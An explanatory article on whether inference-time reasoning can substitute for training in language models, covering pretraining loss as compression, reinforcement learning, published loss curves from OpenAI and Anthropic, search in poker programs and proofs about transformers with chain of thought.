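# Inference-time reasoning and knowledge compressed into model weights: why training still matters for capability

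## Training, stored knowledge and reasoning at inference

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its ability comes partly from training, which compresses patterns and facts from a vast amount of text into the numbers inside the model, and partly from the computation it does when answering a question. Since late 2024, AI companies have greatly improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. Researchers disagree about whether longer thinking can replace more training or only draws on what the model already learned in training.

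The choice between more training and more reasoning at inference is like the choice between two students taking an exam. One has studied chemistry for three years and has two hours to finish. The other has never studied it but has unlimited time and scrap paper. If a question states its own rules, as a logic puzzle does, the extra time may let the second student do as well as the first. If it asks for the boiling point of acetone, extra time won't help her, because nothing in the room bears on the answer. Most real questions require both knowledge and reasoning, and it is much harder to say how far time alone would get her on those. If she could bring a textbook, she could look up the boiling point without having studied or worked out anything.

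The comparison with students misleads in two ways. An unprepared student learns as she works and retains what she learns, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The student can also already read, but a model with no training produces random strings. The disagreement is therefore about how much training a capable model needs and of what kind, not whether it needs any.

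### From raw text to a base model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. Even the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series has 600 million weights.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer starts with random weights and a very large body of text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a program measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. Backpropagation then calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the actual text slightly more likely. This process repeats with batch after batch of text. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it, the hope is that the regularities the model absorbs will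 also help it predict text it has not seen.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Nobody specifies which regularities it should learn. Knowing some grammar and some physics helps it continue "Water boils at", so pretraining rewards both. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or tools.

### Log-perplexity

The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Take a held-out text, meaning one that the developer kept out of training, with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$. Then

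$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero.

Suppose the text is "Water boils at 100 degrees". After "Water boils", the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "at", then 0.25 to "100", then 0.8 to "degrees". The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their sum is 2.303, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of about 0.77, in units called nats. Perplexity is $e^{0.77}$, about 2.15, which means that on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the three values are 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, about 3.3 in total.

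In this example, the token that states the fact, "100", has the highest loss. A model that had stored the boiling point of water more firmly would have a lower loss on that token. But the reported loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and a fall in that average alone does not show whether the model got better at grammar, facts or predicting how programmers name variables.

The average loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If another model split the same passage into two tokens instead of three but gave it the same overall probability, the average would be 1.15 nats instead of 0.77, even though the two models predict the passage equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists this as one of two obvious problems with comparing developers by perplexity. The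 other is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Dividing the total number of bits by the length of the raw text in bytes, as Greene does, avoids the tokenization problem.

### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

Bits also measure the length of a file, and arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress one. The sender and receiver both have a copy of the model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "At" gets a piece of width 0.5. Within that piece, "100" gets a quarter, which leaves 0.125, and "degrees" gets 0.8 of that, which leaves 0.1. The sender transmits a number inside this last piece, and the receiver retraces the divisions to recover the words. Identifying a piece of width 0.1 takes about $\log_2(1/0.1) = 3.3$ bits, the same total as before. Real files need whole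 bits, but this adds only a couple of bits to a long message, not to each token. If the model gave "100" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the final piece would double in width to 0.2 and the message would shrink to 2.3 bits. Each doubling of the probability on the right token saves one bit, so training a model to lower its loss trains it to compress text.

The effect on real text is large. Greene compressed 1 MB of English news from 2026 with Qwen3 models whose weights were released a year earlier, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the articles. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip reduced this to 3.03, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and a model with 14 billion weights to 0.60. The 14-billion model needed 1.87 bits per byte for *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language.

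But the receiver also needs the weights, which take up 600 MB for the smallest model at one byte per weight. Including them, sending the 1 MB of news takes about 4,800 bits per byte of text, compared with 8 uncompressed. Greene extrapolates that the total would be smaller than with zstd, another standard compression program, only once there are about 2.88 GB of text to send. The compressed file is short because most of what the receiver needs to reconstruct the text is already in the weights.

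A sender and receiver can transmit text using a model without sending its weights. They start with the same random weights and train their copies identically on each batch of text as it arrives. The length of the message is then the sum of the losses over the whole training run, plus a small program. The faster the model learns from its training text, the fewer bits are needed to transmit that text, so the phrase "knowledge compressed into weights" is fairly literal.

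### From a base model to a reasoning model

A base model is as likely to continue a question with more questions as with an answer, so developers train it further. They usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the version of RL that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its model R1. The model attempts problems whose answers a machine can check, such as sums or pieces of code. A symbolic mathematics program or a set of tests gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format, not the steps before it, but the model still began to write out intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself.

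Those intermediate steps are the chain of thought. They work by becoming part of the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers, including instructions, documents and its own earlier steps. To calculate 17 × 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then use both numbers from its context to get 408. This doesn't change the model's weights. The intermediate results are only in the text, so they are lost with it unless someone saves them.

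A model can also use computation by answering the same question many times. The answers vary because software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If one try is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is correct, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. For fifty tries, this chance is about 92% when $p$ is 5%, but only about 0.005% when $p$ is one in a million. The probability a model gives to correct answers is its coverage, which determines whether sampling can find them. A vote among the answers, a checker or some other method is still needed to pick out the correct one.

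Inference-time reasoning includes long chains of thought, repeated sampling and organised search over partial solutions, provided the weights stay fixed. Retrieval differs because it adds information as well as computation, by fetching documents from outside the model and placing them in the context.

### Where the computing goes

Developers use computing power for pretraining, RL and inference, the stage at which people use the model. Pretraining and RL change the model's weights, while inference ordinarily leaves them unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that extra search, checking or tool use typically leaves no lasting change in the model once it has answered, and distinguishes these techniques from methods that update the model's state during use. The most relevant of those methods is test-time training, which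 briefly changes some weights to fit the task or document at hand, so it is partly a form of training even though it happens at inference.

A developer pays for training once, and every later question draws on the result. Inference costs recur with each question, and a chain of thought that solves one user's problem doesn't help the next user who asks something similar. But customers can match inference spending to the difficulty of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, for example, come in three sizes, each with roughly five or six settings for reasoning effort. Models learn to work at these levels of effort through training, which is one reason the training and inference budgets are hard to separate in practice.

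Reinforcement learning (RL) used to be a small part of training compared with pretraining, but it has grown fast. A contributor to the online discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that RL had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. This is an outsider's guess, since companies seldom publish how they divide training between the two. If it is even roughly right, "training" can no longer be used to mean only pretraining.

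### Two forms of the claim

The claim that reasoning cannot replace training has a strong and a weak form, and the evidence bears on them differently. The strong form is that pretraining cannot be replaced, so no amount of RL and inference-time reasoning will get from a base model what a better one would deliver. The weak form is that training of some kind cannot be replaced, so reasoning alone, with all the weights fixed, will not deliver what further pretraining or RL would. The strong form implies the weak one, because reasoning alone cannot do what reasoning and RL together cannot. The weak form could still be true if the strong one were false, for example if RL could teach a mediocre base model everything that a better one has stored.

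OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Such scores come from a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one called the ECI, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has an internal version called the AECI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives slightly different scores for the two models, about 129 and 147, but the gap is still wide.

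So pretraining loss doesn't determine what a finished model can do. This doesn't refute the strong form, though. Both models had pretraining of about the same strength, so the comparison shows how much RL and reasoning could add to it, but not whether they could have made up for weaker pretraining. It also doesn't separate the effect of o3's changed weights from that of its longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out more generally that heavier RL, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

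### How the question became live

Until 2024 the main route to a better model was a larger pretraining run. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It scored 135 on the ECI against 129 for the August version of GPT-4o, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The full o1 reached 142 in December, above GPT-4o's range. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137. By then *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) was already citing growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and warning that laws built around ever larger training runs could miss the shift to reasoning.

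The best score on the index did rise almost twice as fast in the later two years of Epoch AI's data as in the two before. But Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says only that it roughly coincides with reasoning models and heavier RL. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a set of unusual coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests this is because RL had not concentrated on such tasks.

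Pretraining returned to the debate on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, leans towards the strong form of the claim. He describes the other techniques in modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. His immediate purpose, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, was to propose pretraining loss as a measure that rival companies could use to coordinate a slowdown. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with his own company's curve and noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. Before these disclosures, outsiders had to judge the state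 of pretraining largely from finished products, which mix the effects of pretraining, RL and inference-time reasoning.

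## The case that training cannot be replaced

Pachocki's essay of November 2026 makes a prominent case for training. He thinks the techniques in modern AI mostly harness what comes from a single, much simpler process, training a compressor. He therefore considers it misleading that modern AI looks, from a distance, like older software, with a different technique for each capability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from the news site overfeed.news, reports his other premise, that a chain of thought does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves. If he is right on both counts, a company can make its products much more capable without any progress in the training they depend on, and an observer has to track compression separately to tell whether training has improved too.

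He also has practical reasons for tracking pretraining loss, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it is slower to hit a ceiling than benchmarks are. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can calculate it before RL begins. Anthropic's Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in basing limits on it.

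But a reason to measure something separately doesn't show that nothing can replace it. A longer exam doesn't change what a student learned beforehand, but it may make up for some of what she didn't learn. Pachocki's essay supports the strong form of the claim only through the idea of harnessing, and there the word "mostly" matters. If RL and reasoning only bring out abilities that pretraining put into the weights, the base model sets a ceiling on both. If they mostly do so, a better base model is a large advantage, but a weaker one with enough RL might still overtake it.

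*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge, fine-tuning and RL let it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use it. This is only a description, but *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI team that included Pachocki, offers some evidence. It found that lower base-model perplexity was associated with better reasoning when the models wrote out no steps. A longer chain of thought can't explain that gain, although some changes to the models' architecture also produced it.

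### Why compression might produce general ability

The idea is older than the essay. In August 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a talk called *An Observation on Generalization* at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He wanted to explain why learning to predict raw data helps with tasks that nobody specified during training. His answer was to imagine compressing two bodies of data, $X$ and $Y$, first apart and then together. If $C$ is the length of the compressed file, compressing them together saves

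$$C(X) + C(Y) - C(X, Y)$$

Suppose $X$ is a shelf of chemistry books that compresses to 1,000,000 bits, and $Y$ is a set of exam answers that compresses to 5,000 bits by itself. Compressed together, they take 1,002,000 bits, which saves 3,000 because the compressor uses regularities in the books to predict the answers. A student would need the same regularities for the exam, and a better compressor finds more of them.

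The best possible compressor would find the shortest program that prints the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and no real compressor can beat it by more than a fixed amount. No algorithm can compute it in general. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network comes close enough to be useful, because the weights amount to a program and training searches for weights that allow a short encoding of the data. If a learner came near the limit, no other method could have got much more help from the same data than it did.

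A month later, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) tried this on images and recorded speech, using predictions from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. (These figures leave out the size of the model itself.) So training on text can produce a very general predictor. The experiment is weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because Chinchilla had little experience of images or sound as raw data. It must have picked up most of the patterns from the earlier part of each sample in its context, with its weights fixed.

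Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also treated pretraining as compression and preferred loss to benchmark scores as a measure of progress. The team connected this with Solomonoff induction, a 1960s theory of ideal prediction that uses every program able to produce the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. On this view, a small improvement in loss can cause a large change in what a model does.

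This theory is limited as an argument against inference-time reasoning because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. The first million digits of pi take up about 415 kilobytes, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all. Someone who has the program and enough time doesn't need to store the digits. No such program exists for a telephone directory, so anyone who wants the numbers has to store them. The theory therefore allows inference-time computation to derive a lot wherever many facts follow from a few rules, but training is still needed to find those rules.

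### Why a chain of thought leaves the loss unchanged

Part of the explanation is how developers calculate pretraining loss. The base model assigns probabilities to existing text and writes nothing of its own, so it has no chance to produce a chain of thought. Letting the finished product think for ten hours per question would not change its base model's loss. Taken this way, Pachocki's premise is true by definition and does not show how useful reasoning is.

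A more interesting version allows the model to think. Suppose it could write a thought before predicting each token. The thought comes from the context, the weights and some random draws, so it adds no information about the next token that wasn't available already. In symbols, if $X$ is the next token, $C$ the context and $Z$ a thought that depends only on $C$ and chance, then

$$H(X \mid C, Z) = H(X \mid C)$$

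where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. Thinking could not lower such a predictor's loss at all.

Real models fall well short of that. After "The product of 17 and 24 is", the right token follows from the context, but a small model may fail to compute it in a single pass through its weights, and writing down the partial products would help. After "The author of this file is", reasoning cannot produce the name unless it is in the weights or the context. Whether thinking lowers a real model's loss therefore depends on how many tokens can be worked out, like the product, and how many must already be stored or given, like the name.

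Average loss over all tokens gives very little weight to some of the tokens users care about most. In ordinary text, few tokens are answers that careful working would reveal. If one in a thousand is, and thinking cuts the loss on it from 5 nats to zero, the average falls by only 0.005 nats. That is small compared with the differences between OpenAI's models, but the same ability could greatly raise a score on a mathematics test, where only such answers count.

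Thinking can even make prediction worse. A good prediction spreads its probability over everything that might come next, whereas a chain of thought tends to settle on one answer. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum". A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. If the model thinks first, settles on one name, and gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, its loss is 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. Averaging the predictions from many separate chains of thought would fix this, since about half would settle on each name, but the model would have to write many chains for every token of text.

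### Training a model to think before it predicts

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2024) trained a model to do this anyway. The training started from Mistral 7B, an open base model with seven billion weights, and used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical and technical web pages. After each token, the model wrote a short hidden thought, then predicted the following tokens with and without it. A small added component learned how to combine the two predictions. RL rewarded thoughts that raised the probability the model assigned to the actual continuation.

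The thoughts made little difference on most tokens, but they improved prediction on the hard ones. Without training on either task, the model also improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Longer thoughts gave larger gains, and training on ordinary web text instead gave smaller ones. The claim that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity is therefore false as a general rule.

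Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to write long chains of thought. They trained it to reason before guessing hard-to-predict tokens in competition mathematics problems and their worked solutions, and rewarded only correct guesses. Before this training, reasoning first lowered the model's accuracy on the easiest group of test tokens from about 42% to about 3%. After the training, its accuracy with reasoning was about 45%. On the hardest group, the trained model got about 24% with reasoning, compared with about 20% for the original model predicting directly. The trained model's accuracy was close to that of a model with 32 billion weights.

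These figures are accuracies, not losses, so the experiment doesn't settle whether thinking lowered the loss, or by how much. A model can guess right more often and still have a worse log-perplexity if it is too confident when it is wrong, as in the case of the two variable names.

The collapse to 3% is the most informative result here. The model could already reason, but reasoning was useless for this task until further training taught it how, although some of the failures may have been due to format. In both experiments, a chain of thought improved prediction only after RL had changed the weights, as we would expect if the weak form of the claim were true. The results support the strong form less well, because RL plus thinking improved prediction about as much as more than doubling the model's size would have. But that equivalence held for one kind of text, and both teams started with a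 model that someone else had already pretrained at great expense.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI calculated the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed set of held-out text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news, and 机器之心 reports several later values. The last column of the table shows the perplexity for each loss.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
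|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These small differences add up because they apply to every token. Over a 1,000-token file, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 nats per token totals 230 nats, so the later model gives the whole file a probability about $10^{100}$ times higher. The gain is unlikely to be spread evenly, because much of any program consists of brackets and repeated names that GPT-3.5 could already predict. If the whole improvement fell on one token in twenty, GPT-6.2 Astra would give each of those tokens about a hundred times the probability that GPT-3.5 did. Some of those tokens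 are presumably in places where predicting the next line requires understanding what the program is for.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. It concludes that, GPT-4.5 aside, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. This is a problem for the strong form of the claim, because the models improved a great deal while the base hardly changed. A defender can reply that the base already contained far more than was evident in GPT-4, and that OpenAI used RL and reasoning to draw out more of it over those years. OpenAI's releases also reflect what it chose to sell rather than the best base model it could train. GPT-4.5, released two months before o3, had a clearly lower loss.

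*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that the loss fell faster from early 2026. The analysis fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Most of the drop within 2026 came late, as GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

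OpenAI's chart plots losses against time, so it doesn't show whether the lower losses came from larger training runs or from better methods and data. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that better methods can improve models substantially. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had often assumed. Even if nothing can replace pretraining, pretraining runs may not have to keep growing.

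Pachocki also links abilities to particular losses. He says a model with a loss near 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. If METR's line continued from GPT-6.2 Astra, released models would enter that range around April 2027, and the internal model has already covered about half the distance. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

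The range is hard to interpret. It includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is a loss of exactly one bit per token, but no theory makes that a threshold. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki is extrapolating from a handful of past cases, and those cases don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI's strongest models of 2026 also used RL and long chains of thought. A loss of 0.76 may have been necessary for the mathematics, or it may just be the loss OpenAI's base models had reached when the other techniques were ready.

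Measured ability has not sped up as much as compression. 机器之心 reports that METR's analysis put the acceleration in loss at between about 4 and 10 times, and found no acceleration of that size in the ECI. Perhaps RL contributed less in 2026 than in the previous two years, so a much better base only kept the total rising at its usual rate. The index may also be a poor measure of whatever the new base models are better at, or the loss on this particular text may exaggerate the change.

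### Disputes over the measurement

The text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company admits that there isn't much of it. The small size matters less when comparing two models, because both are tested on the same tokens and an unusually hard passage raises both losses. The code is also private, so it is unlikely to have entered a training set through the public internet. A bigger problem than size is that a model trained on more code would predict this text better without knowing any more medicine or history.

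Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection within days. He worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI trained its recent models with more emphasis on code. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible.

Changes to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also have affected the losses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, and each token then carries more of the total loss. If it used 5% fewer tokens for this code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then reflect a real improvement, and models would have improved more during the flat years than the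 losses suggest. The change can't explain the drop in 2026, because it happened two years earlier. A second tokenizer change could have produced that drop by itself only if it split the same code into about 18% more tokens.

The best evidence on Ord's point comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, and calculated the losses of their base models. He used nine sets of text in three groups (web pages, code and a miscellaneous group), all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for the models' different tokenizers. Losses on the three groups rose and fell together closely, and swapping one group for another barely changed his main estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Single sets of text agreed less reliably, and OpenAI's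 figures come from a single set.

Ivanov's result makes it less likely that code is a bad stand-in for text in general. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted its training towards code in 2026, which is the change that would bend the curve. He also notes that, in principle, loss and ability can be only loosely connected. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. A high loss may therefore reflect only a quirk of the model's output, though a low loss is still good evidence that the model has absorbed a lot.

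A curve that Anthropic drew from its own models offers a partial check, though its values are on a different scale, so only the shape is worth comparing. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an internal model reached 0.225 that November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year for the first three years and 0.043 a year after that. The outlet describes this as a marked steepening, but the rate about doubled rather than rising sevenfold, and the increase is smaller still if only released models are counted, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did for OpenAI.

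The two companies' progress looks much more alike over the whole period. The loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The two losses are on different scales, so comparing the percentages is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that some of OpenAI's sudden acceleration made up for three years in which its released base models had barely improved.

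## The case that reasoning can do most of the work

OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, although their pretraining loss barely changed. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had seen something similar in poker, where research labs spent years making their programs bigger, but a few seconds of calculation during play helped far more. His case for reasoning starts from that result, and proofs about what language models can compute give it independent support.

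### Seconds of search in poker

A poker program does the equivalent of training before the match. It plays against itself an enormous number of times and works out how often to bet, call or fold in each situation. There are far too many situations to store separately, so it treats similar ones alike, and a bigger model is one that makes finer distinctions. Brown (2026), in his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, describes how the labs' annual contest turned into a competition to scale these models up. In 2015 his team at Carnegie Mellon University matched its program, Claudico, against four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, or about 7,300 in total. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.)

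Claudico relied mostly on a strategy computed beforehand, whereas the professionals could stop and think. Brown and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, then made much more use of search. When a hand reached a particular point, the program computed a new strategy for that point alone. It considered the cards the opponent might hold and how the opponent would likely respond with each, and kept adjusting until neither side could gain much by changing its play. In a talk at the TED AI conference in October 2024, Brown said that twenty seconds of search improved play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. His lecture slides plot this kind of scaling for a medium-sized version of poker, not the full game that professionals play.

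Search also worked in the full game. In January 2017 the team's next program, Libratus, beat professionals over 120,000 hands. According to the slides for Brown's doctoral thesis, its training took 3 million core-hours and cost about $100,000. It used 1,200 processor cores during play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) described a program that searched only part of the way to the end of a hand. It ran on four cores and beat two earlier top programs. By 2019 Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables, cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 cores. Computing power fell during play as well as in training, so more computation during play had not simply replaced training. Better algorithms must have reduced both.

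Search has a large advantage over training in poker because it only has to deal with the position that arose, while training has to prepare the program for every position that could. But poker suits search unusually well. Its rules are fixed, so the program can calculate exactly what each bet might lead to, the chips provide a clear score, and an opponent's two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown explained that the same methods break down in the board game Stratego, where 40 hidden pieces allow close to 40 factorial arrangements, or about $10^{48}$. Mathematics and most other work also lack an advantage that he pointed out in two-player poker, which has a strategy that cannot lose on average and that a program converges on by playing against itself.

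Poker is therefore like the exam question that states its own rules. The result shows how much thinking time can help on such a question, but it would be a mistake to expect a ratio of 100,000 to 1 on other kinds of questions.

### From games to language

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also depended on thinking time. It took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown says it was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. But its search method didn't work for poker, as he noted in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview about o1. Each game needed its own technique, and he wanted a general one.

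Language models already had one general technique, which was to sample many answers and take a vote. According to Brown's lecture, this raised Google's model Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but such gains level off before 100 samples. RL then produced models that made good use of a long chain of thought, which can be about anything that can be put into words. o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and by 2026 the software around a model could keep it on one task for days or weeks. Brown infers that weights become "relatively less important" as inference matters more, but adds that keeping them secure still matters enormously.

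He thinks extra time helps when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, as with a Sudoku, and doesn't help with recalling a fact such as the capital of Bhutan. He also thinks a model must be fairly capable before longer reasoning helps much. It would have added almost nothing to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. Latent Space adds that the o1 breakthrough may have needed a base model as strong as GPT-4, but describes this as a hypothesis that nobody has isolated in an experiment.

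With unlimited time, a computer could solve a checkable problem without any training. Brown gives the example of a computer that writes out every possible proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, until one of them proves the theorem. But if each token were a choice among 1,000, there would be $10^{300}$ possible proofs just 100 tokens long. A trained model can search for a proof because its weights concentrate probability on the few continuations that look promising. Training and search can partly substitute for each other on a problem like this, but without some training the search is too large to be practical.

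### What written steps add to a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier tokens and transforms it. Producing a token takes one pass through the layers, however hard the question is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that this limits what one pass can compute. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, even a transformer with ideal weights cannot solve certain step-by-step problems in one pass for inputs of every length.

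Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and a model must work out their order after a list of instructions. Each instruction is either "swap the first two books" or "move the first book to the end". Such a rearrangement is called a permutation. If the list is swap, move, swap, the shelf goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. A model that writes down the order after each instruction needs only the latest order and the next instruction to work out the next order. Five books have 120 possible orders, so with two possible instructions there are 240 cases to store in the weights, however long the list is.

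If the model follows one instruction per layer in a single pass, it will run out of layers on a long list. It could instead combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list will need more layers than any fixed number, and complexity theorists generally believe that no better method avoids this problem.

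"Eventually" can be a long way off, though, since a model with a hundred layers could in principle have room for twenty rounds. The limit matters more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind. One likely example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and repeating. In general, nobody knows how to get the thousandth result much faster than by calculating the 999 before it. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a proof by Li and colleagues that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems, which would otherwise require proportionally many layers. Feng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

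Merrill and Sabharwal's contribution is to relate the number of written steps to what a model can solve. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If they grow in proportion to the length, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The bookshelf is such a machine, with 120 states. If the steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The central result is

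$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

where $n$ is the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of steps. It means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in about $t(n)$ steps, then some transformer can solve it with about $t(n)$ written ones. In the proof, each token that the transformer writes records one change to the machine's memory. To read a memory cell, the transformer looks back through its own text for the latest change to that cell.

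This supports the case for small models, because the weights don't have to grow with the problem. A Turing machine can also run programs it receives as input, so in principle one small set of weights could run a huge range of programs placed in its context, given enough steps, although something still has to supply the right program.

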